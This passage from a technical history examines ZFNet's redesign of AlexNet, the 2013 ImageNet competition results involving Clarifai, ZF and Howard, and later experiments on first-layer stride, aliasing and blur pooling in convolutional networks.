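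Alternatively, the AlexNet copy may have had the split while the other three networks did not. The gains attributed to the redesign and to the wide layers would then both include the effect of the dense connections. If the remaining effects added up, a dense AlexNet would have an error of about 16.4 + 16.5 − 16.0 = 16.9%, and the redesign would account for only 0.4 points of the improvement in either column. Nobody measured this network for the paper, so 16.9% is only an illustration. Training one more network for about 12 days, with AlexNet's first two layers, dense connections and the original middle layers, would have decided between the two explanations. Other researchers later ran more controlled comparisons of the stride.

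The redesign looks better when judged on computation as well as accuracy. The network in Zeiler's thesis needed about 2.35 billion multiply-adds in its convolutional layers and 24 days of training on one GTX 580. ZFNet achieved almost the same error, 16.5% instead of 16.4%, with less than half the computation and half the training time. It also had about 62 million weights instead of 108 million. Even if the smaller filters and stride did little for accuracy in the wide network, they may have allowed a network that needed much less computation to nearly match it.

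### Two versions of the abstract

Zeiler and Fergus changed their explanation of the improvement over AlexNet between versions of the paper's abstract. The abstract listed under the first posting date, 12 November 2013, introduces the visualization technique and then the study of individual layers, followed by "This enables us to find model architectures that outperform Krizhevsky". In the third version, dated 28 November, they credit the visualizations, writing that "used in a diagnostic role, these visualizations allow us to find model architectures" that beat AlexNet. The study of individual layers comes afterwards, as a separate contribution.

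"This" in the earlier abstract could refer to the visualizations as well as to the layer study, but Zeiler's thesis makes the intended meaning clearer. Its chapter on the project opens with nearly the same text as the first posting's abstract and seems to describe the same version of the network. Zeiler writes there that the layer-size experiments show how to improve AlexNet, by adding feature maps to the middle layers. The chapter describes the deconvnet in full and mentions diagnosing problems as one of its uses, but it reports no fault in AlexNet's first layer and no change to that layer's filters or stride.

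The first improvement on AlexNet therefore seems to have come from resizing layers, when Zeiler and Fergus already had the visualization method. The redesign of the first layer appeared in the paper at most 16 days later. Since training one ZFNet took about 12 days, they had probably begun work on it around the time of the first posting or earlier. The change of wording may reflect a new result and not just a new description of an old one. But it doesn't show that the pictures came first, because Zeiler and Fergus could have tried a smaller stride for other reasons and then found that the pictures looked cleaner.

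The later abstract's claim is most reasonable for the single ZFNet with 16.5% error, whose changes match the faults that Zeiler and Fergus describe. The claim is less accurate for their best results, the wide network's 16.0% and the six-network average of 14.8%, because these also depend on larger middle layers. The first version had already introduced those layers because of the resizing experiments.

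## The ImageNet 2013 competition

Clarifai, rather than ZFNet, won the 2013 ImageNet competition. Matthew Zeiler founded the company as he was finishing his doctorate. He and Fergus also entered together as a team called ZF, which came third. Both teams told the organizers that deconvnet pictures had helped them choose their networks, but neither described the networks in enough detail for anyone to check how much.

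### The results

The organizers kept the classes, training images and test images from 2012, so the error rates from the two years are comparable. The table shows the best entry from each of the top five teams, according to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*.

| Team | Top-5 error, test | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 11.2% (11.7% without outside data) | several networks averaged |
| National University of Singapore | 13.0% | networks combined with hand-designed descriptors |
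| ZF | 13.5% | five networks averaged |
| Andrew Howard, a consultant | 13.6% | ten networks averaged |
| OverFeat, New York University | 14.2% | seven networks averaged |

Clarifai's 11.2% entry included a network trained on 5,000 categories, which required outside data. Its single network, trained only on the supplied images, had an error of 12.5%, lower than any other team's average of several networks. Among the other teams' single networks, OverFeat's had an error of 15.7%, Oxford's 17.7%, and Berkeley's copy of AlexNet 19.2%. Averaging lowered Clarifai's error by only 0.8 points, so most of its lead came from the quality of the individual network.

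The Singapore team had retrained its best entry on the validation images. Without that step its error was 13.3%, still ahead of ZF.

Russakovsky and colleagues estimated how much each score depended on the choice of test images by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 100,000. The 99.9% confidence interval was 11.4% to 12.1% for Clarifai without outside data and 12.6% to 13.3% for Singapore, so the choice of images does not explain Clarifai's win. The intervals for ZF and Howard almost coincide, and ZF's lead of 44 images is too small to show which system was better.

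### How ZFNet came to get the credit

The confusion probably arises partly because Zeiler was on both teams. CrazyEngineers dates Clarifai's founding to November 2013, the month he and Fergus posted their paper. At the competition's workshop on 7 December, Zeiler gave the first talk after the awards. ImageNet (2013) lists the talk as "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks", the paper's title with one word added. Russakovsky and colleagues also cite the same two papers for Clarifai and ZF in their list of teams. A reader could easily conclude that the paper describes the winning network.

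Some online guides confuse the two. Papernotes' *ZFNet* associates the network with the winner's 11.7% error. Abai's *A Decade of Deep CNN Archs* correctly says that ZFNet did not win but calls it the runner-up. The Singapore team was the runner-up, and even the ZF team's entry was only third.

Clarifai's publicity can also mislead. In Crayon Data's *Interview with Clarifai founder Matthew Zeiler*, Zeiler says his first models won the top five places, and NYU Langone repeats the claim on a page about the company. The claim is true only if places are counted by entry rather than by team, because all five entries were Clarifai's.

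Zeiler and Fergus did not claim the win for their published network. In a footnote to the November 2013 version, they noted that competition entries had already surpassed their result. In the 2014 version, they wrote that their model was "some way short of the winner", citing Zeiler's Clarifai entry. Their results table includes the Clarifai and Howard entries but omits their own ZF entry, which had done slightly better than Howard's.

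### What Clarifai disclosed

Zeiler was the only member of the Clarifai team. In his description for the organizers, he wrote that the network had 65 million parameters and trained for ten days on one Nvidia GPU. He subtracted the average image, trained on random 224-pixel crops and their mirror images, and used dropout. AlexNet's training had included all of these steps. If the description is complete, the architecture is the main remaining explanation for the lower error.

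Zeiler credited the deconvnet for that architecture. He wrote that with the visualizations "it became clearer what makes the model perform", and that he chose "a powerful architecture" on that basis. He did not give the number of layers or feature maps, the filter widths, or the strides.

The winning network had 65 million parameters, close to ZFNet's 62 million and well below the wide ZFNet's 108 million, so it was probably not the wide network from the paper. But the total doesn't show whether its convolutional layers were similar to ZFNet's, because ZFNet's five convolutional layers have fewer than 4 million weights combined. Zeiler could have doubled the number of weights in each of them and still had a network of about 66 million parameters.

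Howard (2013), a competitor, wrote in *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* that Zeiler and Fergus's paper "partially detailed" Clarifai's winning entry. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), also competitors, wrote in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* that the best 2013 entries used smaller filters and a smaller stride in the first layer, which they give as 7 by 7 pixels and 2. Their remark shows that they believed the winner had a first layer like ZFNet's. They may be right, but their sources are Zeiler and Fergus's paper and one by the OverFeat team, not a disclosure by Clarifai.

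Zeiler was still presenting the method in the same terms years later. insideHPC's *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduces a video of one of his talks with a summary that closely follows the paper's abstract. The summary describes the architectures as ones that "perform exceedingly well" instead of ones that "outperform Krizhevsky". None of these accounts includes the layer sizes of the winning network.

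### Whether ZF entered the published network

The ZF team submitted five averages of several networks:

| ZF entry | Top-5 error, test |
|---|---|
| Five networks with four architectures | 13.5% |
| Five networks, one of them "big" | 13.7% |
| Five networks, one of them "long" | 13.9% |
| Five identical networks and one different | 13.9% |
| Five networks of the same size | 14.1% |

The paper's closest match is an average of five ZFNets, which had an error of 15.3% on the same test images. The competition entry with five networks of the same size made about 1,200 fewer errors, so Zeiler and Fergus probably did not enter the networks they published.

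The wide ZFNet doesn't explain the gap either. A single wide network had a test error of 16.1%. If averaging five of them helped as much as averaging five ordinary ZFNets did, the result would be about 14.9%, still well above 14.1%.

Training may explain some of the difference. Zeiler and Fergus describe only ten fixed crops per image in the paper, but in their competition description they report random crops, which would give the network many more versions of each photograph. The entry could have improved on ZFNet through better training, different layers, or both. When they called their six-network average of 14.8% the best published result, they already had an unpublished result of 13.5%.

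ZF's error fell by 0.6 points when five networks of the same size were replaced with five that had four different architectures. The new architectures may have been individually better, but different networks also tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their predictions improves accuracy. ZF submitted no single network, so its results don't show how much each effect contributed.

### Howard's improvements without a redesign

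Howard came within 0.05 points of ZF while leaving AlexNet's convolutional layers unchanged. He started from Krizhevsky's published code, and his improvement came from how he used the images. He also doubled the size of the fully connected layers, but this made almost no difference to the top-5 error.

AlexNet was trained on crops from a central square of each photograph, which by Howard's estimate discarded about 30% of the pixels. Howard took crops from the whole photograph instead, so some of them could include a cat's ears and tail. He also multiplied the contrast, brightness and colour each by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

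At test time, AlexNet averages its predictions for ten versions of an image, made from five crops and their reflections. Howard repeated this at three image sizes for each of three overlapping squares that together covered the whole photograph, which gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 90 predictions.

| Single network | Top-5 error, validation |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, as published | 18.2% |
| Howard's training, 10 predictions | 17.4% |
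| with three sizes, 30 predictions | 16.7% |
| with three squares, 30 predictions | 16.4% |
| with both, 90 predictions | 15.9% |
| best 10 of the 90 predictions | 16.0% |

Howard chose the best ten predictions by starting with the most accurate one and repeatedly adding whichever helped most. They take no more computation than AlexNet's original ten, but they lowered the error by 1.4 points. Altogether, he reduced the error of a single network by 2.3 points, compared with 1.7 for ZFNet's redesign. About two thirds of his gain came from changes made after training.

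He then trained a second set of networks on close-ups, using 128-pixel patches enlarged to 224 pixels. He started them from the weights of his finished networks, which cut their training from 90 epochs to 30. A single close-up network had an error rate of 16.2%, slightly worse than the 15.8% of an ordinary one. But averaging the predictions of one of each lowered the error to 14.5%, the same as averaging five ordinary networks. His competition entry combined five of each.

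### How much credit visualization deserves

The claim that visualization produced the winning architecture comes from Zeiler. Russakovsky and colleagues state it as fact in their review of the competition, writing that Clarifai's architectures "were chosen using the visualization technique" of Zeiler and Fergus. They seem to have taken this from the team's own description, so their review is not independent evidence. They kept the description's reference to the 2011 deconvolutional model, but they cite that paper for GPU training, whereas Zeiler had cited it for the visualizations.

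Zeiler was in a good position to know how he had chosen the network, and there is no particular reason to doubt that he looked at the visualizations. But he would also have seen the validation errors, which alone may be enough to pick the better of two networks. To credit the visualizations, one would need to know which changes they suggested and whether Zeiler would have tried those changes anyway. He and Fergus reported changes prompted by visualizations for ZFNet's first layer, but Zeiler gave no such example for Clarifai.

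The ZF result makes it harder to attribute Clarifai's lead to visualization. Zeiler was on both teams and both used the deconvnet, so access to the method cannot explain why Clarifai's best average without outside data beat ZF's by 1.8 points. Zeiler may have used the method more effectively the second time, for Clarifai, or made other improvements that he did not describe.

Howard's result shows how large such improvements could be. The Clarifai description does not cover how the network made its predictions at test time, and Howard gained about 1.5 points from that stage alone. If ZFNet gained as much as Howard did from all of his improvements, its error would fall from 16.5% to about 14.2%. That is still 1.7 points above Clarifai's single network, so Clarifai probably had a better architecture, a better training method or both.

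Other teams also improved on AlexNet without mentioning visualization. The University of Amsterdam and its spin-off Euvision averaged networks similar to AlexNet, with 76 million parameters and 300 epochs of training, and had an error of 14.3%. AlexNet's five-network average had an error of 16.4% on the same images the year before. A team could train longer, use more varied images and improve its averaging without visualizing its networks.

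ZF's architectures seem to have helped. The team matched Howard with half as many networks and described using only random crops and reflections, with none of his changes to colour or scale. Even its five networks of the same size had an error of 14.1%, compared with 14.5% on the validation images for five of Howard's ordinary ones. This is reasonable evidence that Zeiler and Fergus had found better architectures than AlexNet's. But they had also been resizing layers by trial and error, so crediting the winning design to visualization would require at least its layer sizes and a copy of AlexNet trained and tested in the same way.

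## Later tests of the aliasing diagnosis and the smaller stride

Zeiler and Fergus's redesign is based on the claims that AlexNet's coarse first-layer sampling reduces accuracy and that aliasing is the reason. Using a smaller stride is not enough to test the second claim, because it reduces aliasing and also passes more detail to the later layers. Blurring the feature maps before sampling them reduces aliasing without adding detail, so it helps separate the two effects.

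### First layers under one training procedure

Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, trained three eight-layer networks with the same software and procedure. CNN-F has a first layer like AlexNet's, and CNN-M has one like ZFNet's. CNN-S keeps CNN-M's first-layer filters and stride but samples more finely in the second layer.

| | CNN-F | CNN-M | CNN-S |
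|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer filters | 64 of 11 × 11, stride 4 | 96 of 7 × 7, stride 2 | 96 of 7 × 7, stride 2 |
| Pooling stride after layer 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Second-layer stride | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Filters in each of layers 3 to 5 | 256 | 512 | 512 |
| Top-5 error | 16.7% | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Time per image | 0.13 s | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |

CNN-M's error is 3.0 points lower than CNN-F's, nearly twice the gain Zeiler and Fergus reported for ZFNet. But CNN-M also has twice as many filters in layers 3 to 5. By the usual count, its convolutional layers need about 1.58 billion multiply-adds, compared with 0.67 billion for CNN-F, and the wider layers account for roughly three quarters of the increase. Zeiler and Fergus had already lowered ZFNet's top-5 error by 0.5 points when they widened these layers without changing the first layer. The comparison therefore fits the first claim but doesn't show how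 much the stride contributed.

CNN-F has a stride of 4 and fewer filters than AlexNet, yet its error is almost as low as ZFNet's 16.5%. Chatfield and colleagues think their networks beat earlier versions mainly because the training crops came from the whole photograph instead of its central square. If they are right, the change in cropping reduced error about as much as the ZFNet redesign did.

CNN-M and CNN-S give a cleaner comparison because they have the same number and sizes of filters. Units in layers 3 to 5 are 16 pixels apart in CNN-M and 12 in CNN-S, so CNN-S has larger maps in those layers. Its error rate was 0.6 percentage points lower, which suggests that finer sampling helps, although the change here came after the first convolution.

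*OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013), which Fergus also co-wrote, states the first claim outright, saying that a larger stride is "beneficial for speed but will hurt accuracy". Its "fast" network has 11-pixel first-layer filters at a stride of 4, and its "accurate" network has 7-pixel filters at a stride of 2. With predictions averaged over the same four image sizes, the fast network had a top-5 error of 16.39% and the accurate one 14.18%. The accurate network also has nearly twice as many connections and an extra convolutional layer, so this comparison, like the one between CNN-F and CNN-M, does not isolate the effect of stride. The team's entry in the 2013 competition averaged seven fast networks, so Simonyan and Zisserman were wrong to list OverFeat among that year's entries with a smaller first-layer stride.

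### A stride of 4 that did better

One comparison favored the larger stride. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014) retrained ZFNet and a modified AlexNet, matching the number of filters layer by layer. The modified AlexNet, which kept its 11-pixel first-layer filters and stride of 4, had a top-5 error of 13.92%, compared with 14.76% for ZFNet. Its error was also lower in both tests of the paper's new pooling method, by 0.6 points in one and 0.3 in the other.

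The modification moved the first two pooling steps one layer later, to follow layers 2 and 3. Without pooling after layer 1, layer 2 receives maps 55 units wide instead of 27, with units spaced 4 pixels apart instead of 8. ZFNet's layer 2 receives maps of the same width and spacing, but ZFNet produces them by sampling every 2 pixels and then pooling.

The first convolution in the modified network thus samples as coarsely as the one Zeiler and Fergus blamed, yet the network was more accurate than ZFNet. This is hard to explain if aliasing at that step does serious damage. However, the modified network trained for 90 epochs and ZFNet for 70. Its second and third layers also work on larger maps, so its convolutions need about 3.0 billion multiply-adds if its connections are dense, or 1.9 billion if it kept AlexNet's split. ZFNet's need about 1.1 billion. The extra computation could have offset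 some harm from aliasing, so the result shows only that a network with a stride of 4 can beat ZFNet.

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, came closer to isolating the value of fine detail. They trained an AlexNet-like network on images 96, 128, 180 and 224 pixels wide, and accuracy rose roughly in line with width. They then repeated the test but enlarged the first layer's filters and stride along with the image, which kept the maps after the first pooling step the same size. Larger images still supplied finer detail, but the later layers no longer covered more positions. Most of the gain disappeared, at least above a minimum image size. Mishkin and colleagues concluded that larger images help mainly by enlarging the maps in deeper layers.

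Their pooling tests suggest the same thing. The standard network, which used 128-pixel images, produced final feature maps 3 units wide and had a top-1 accuracy of 47.1%. Smaller pooling windows gave final maps 4 units wide and 48.4% accuracy. Padding the original windows gave maps 5 units wide and 48.8% accuracy.

This finding fits CNN-S and the modified AlexNet, which both have larger maps in some middle layers. It fits ZFNet less well, because ZFNet's maps from layer 2 upwards are no larger than AlexNet's. The first claim therefore has good support if it means that early downsampling reduces accuracy, but much weaker support if it refers only to the stride of the first convolution.

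### First layers after 2013

ZFNet's choice of 7-pixel filters and a stride of 2 lasted for years. GoogLeNet, described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), used it and won the 2014 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 6.7%. ResNet, the dominant design of the following years, used it too. But the success of these networks is weak evidence for the value of that choice, because both differ from AlexNet in almost every other respect. Simonyan and Zisserman write that GoogLeNet shrinks its maps aggressively in the first layers to save computation, which is a reason to sample more coarsely rather than more finely.

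Their own network, VGG, came second in 2014 with an error of 7.3%. It applies 3-by-3 filters at every pixel, and only its pooling layers skip positions. Simonyan and Zisserman explain that three 3-by-3 layers in a row cover the same area as one 7-by-7 layer but apply three ReLUs instead of one. The three layers also need fewer weights. With C feature maps going in and out of each layer, they need 3 × 9 × C² = 27C² weights instead of 49C². The explanation does not mention aliasing.

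Simonyan and Zisserman tested part of this reasoning by replacing each pair of 3-by-3 layers in one VGG network with a single 5-by-5 layer, which raised the top-1 error by 7 points. Both versions had a convolutional stride of 1, so the benefit of the small filters came from stacking them rather than from finer sampling. ZFNet narrowed its filters without adding layers, so it could not have benefited from stacking.

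### Blurring before sampling

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, tested the second claim more directly. He kept the total downsampling of several standard networks the same but added a blur before the network discards positions. For max pooling, he took the maximum at every position, applied a small blur filter, and then skipped positions.

In his example, pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one position, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur before the sampling, the two results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer.

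The same method can be applied to a strided convolution by computing the responses at every position, applying the ReLU, blurring, and then skipping positions. This required too much computation for AlexNet's first layer, so Zhang computed the responses every 2 pixels, blurred them, and kept every second one, for a total stride of 4. Stripes with fewer than 4 pixels per cycle can still alias, but those with 4 to 8 pixels per cycle, which ZFNet's smaller stride also protects, should alias much less.

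Zhang measured top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, and also consistency, which is how often a network gives the same label to two shifted crops of one photograph. The blur filters in the table run along both axes, and larger filters blur more.

| Blur weights | AlexNet accuracy | AlexNet consistency | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.55% | 78.18% | 76.16% | 89.20% |
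| 1, 1 | 57.24% | 81.33% | 76.81% | 89.96% |
| 1, 2, 1 | 56.90% | 82.15% | 76.83% | 90.91% |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 56.58% | 82.51% | 77.04% | 91.31% |

With the strongest blur, AlexNet had its best consistency but classified only about 15 more of the 50,000 validation images correctly than with no blur. The weakest blur gave the best accuracy, a gain of 0.7 points. ZFNet's gain in top-1 accuracy over Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet was three times as large, at 2.1 points. Zhang applied the blur to AlexNet's three pooling layers as well as its first convolution, so the first layer may account for only part of the 0.7 points.

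Zhang's results with blurring are the best available evidence on the second claim, and they suggest that aliasing caused only a small part of AlexNet's avoidable errors. They are inconclusive because blurring removes real detail as well as false patterns, so a strong blur might fix some errors and cause nearly as many. Zhang also started from a later version of AlexNet and does not report how much its accuracy varies between training runs.

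Among Zhang's ImageNet networks, ResNet-18 had the largest accuracy gain, from 69.74% to 71.69%. Zhang had left its first convolution unchanged to save computation, so the gain came entirely from reducing aliasing in later downsampling steps.

Zhang suggests that blurring acts as regularization, helping a network generalize beyond its training images. His tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, support this. When he trained a VGG network without shifting the images, the strongest blur raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% and consistency from 88.1% to 98.1%. With randomly shifted training images, the same blur still raised consistency, from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy on shifted test images fell from 93.8% to 93.2%. Much of the accuracy benefit on CIFAR-10 therefore came from making up for missing shifts in the training data. AlexNet and ZFNet were both trained on shifted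 crops.

He also made the blur weights trainable. With the five-weight filter, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% while accuracy held steady, so training for correct labels evidently does little to suppress aliasing.

He and Sun (2014) had earlier tested a similar change in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*. Their networks all began with 7-pixel filters at a stride of 2. In several of them, they max-pooled at every position and moved the pooling stride into the next convolution, which placed learned filters between the max operation and the subsampling. With the same theoretical amount of computation, top-5 error fell in three networks, from 13.9% to 13.5%, from 13.3% to 13.0% and from 12.5% to 12.0%. Less aliasing is only one possible explanation, because the learned filters can smooth the signal but don't have to.

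### One-pixel shifts

Aliasing has a clearer effect on how a network responds to small movements of an image. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and checked whether a network's top guess changed. For ordinary crops, it changed 6 to 7% of the time in three networks from the PyTorch library. When they shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background, it changed 18 to 20% of the time in the same networks and 29% of the time in a version of ResNet-50 from another library.

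Blurring helped less than one might expect. For shrunken photographs, Zhang's networks with the strongest blur still changed their predictions about 15% of the time. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to the ReLU, which can create new fine patterns after the blur has removed old ones. In their example, a single bright point passes through the filter 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Sampling every second position gives 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on the point's position. Both add up to 8, so a later layer that sums the map would give the same result for either. But if the next ReLU has a bias of −5, it outputs only zeros in the first case and a positive value in the second.

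They also trained two AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with downsampling and one without. The network without downsampling gave identical outputs for shifted images, but both networks were about 80% accurate. This is evidence against both of Zeiler and Fergus's claims, since removing coarse sampling and the aliasing it causes did not noticeably improve accuracy. The result may not carry over to ImageNet, though, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and have little fine texture.

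Azulay and Weiss suggest that sensitivity to shifts lowers accuracy so little because photographers tend to centre their subjects and show them at similar sizes, a bias shared by the training and test images. The networks were stable on photographs that closely resembled training images and unstable on unusual ones. An ordinary test set contains mostly typical photographs, so a network can have serious aliasing and still score well.

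Other tests suggest that a smaller stride and blurring have similar benefits for stability. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) varied the first-layer stride and the position of the blur in an AlexNet that judged how similar two images look. Reducing the stride, blurring strided convolutions and blurring pooling layers were the most effective ways to make its judgements robust to tiny shifts. This supports the idea that the stride of 4 makes AlexNet less stable, but the test used similarity judgements rather than ImageNet labels.

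However, consistency is an imperfect measure of aliasing. Chaman and Dokmanić made a ResNet-18 perfectly consistent without any blur. At a stride of 2, a two-dimensional map splits into four possible grids of positions. Their method keeps the grid whose values have the greatest total energy, instead of always keeping the same one. If the image moves by one pixel, the same values land on a different grid, and the network selects them again. Consistency rose from 90.88% to 100%, compared with 98.19% for the strongest blur. With this method, the network was 100% consistent even before training. The selected values can still contain aliased patterns, but these patterns no longer change when the image moves by a whole pixel.

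*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) attributes inconsistent outputs for shifted images to two separate causes, aliasing and sampling at different positions after the shift. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes the inconsistency to the fixed sampling grid, which ignores the image's content. According to *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), selecting the grid based on the image gives perfect consistency only for whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the image's edges, whereas anti-aliasing also helps with shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

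Layers that rescale a network's activations can also cause aliasing. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) examines these layers and shows that a layer that handles whole-pixel shifts correctly also handles fractional ones if and only if it does not alias. Haider and colleagues propose using their measure of aliasing in strided layers as a training penalty. This could help test Zeiler and Fergus's diagnosis, because it would discourage aliasing in AlexNet's first layer without changing its stride or filter width.

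### Networks that cut images into patches

Many later networks sample even more coarsely than AlexNet. A vision transformer typically cuts the image into separate squares 16 pixels wide and turns each into a list of numbers, which is equivalent to a convolution with 16-pixel filters and a stride of 16. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, uses 4-pixel filters and a stride of 4. Both are far more accurate on ImageNet than AlexNet or ZFNet, but they also have many more layers and newer training methods. Their accuracy shows that a good network can have a coarse first layer, but not that the coarseness is harmless.

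The number of filters helps explain why. A 16 × 16-pixel colour patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, and a common version of the vision transformer turns it into 768 numbers. Such a layer can keep all the information in the patch if its filters differ enough, even though each filter samples the image very coarsely. The smallest standard ConvNeXt, like AlexNet, has 96 first-layer filters at a stride of 4, which gives 96 responses for every 48 new pixel values.

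After its first layer, AlexNet applies a ReLU and then pools its maps from 55 units wide to 27. ConvNeXt does neither immediately after its first layer, and it keeps its maps 56 units wide for several more layers. The modified AlexNet that beat ZFNet also used a stride of 4 and delayed pooling. The early pooling in the original AlexNet may therefore have done more harm than the stride that Zeiler and Fergus blamed.
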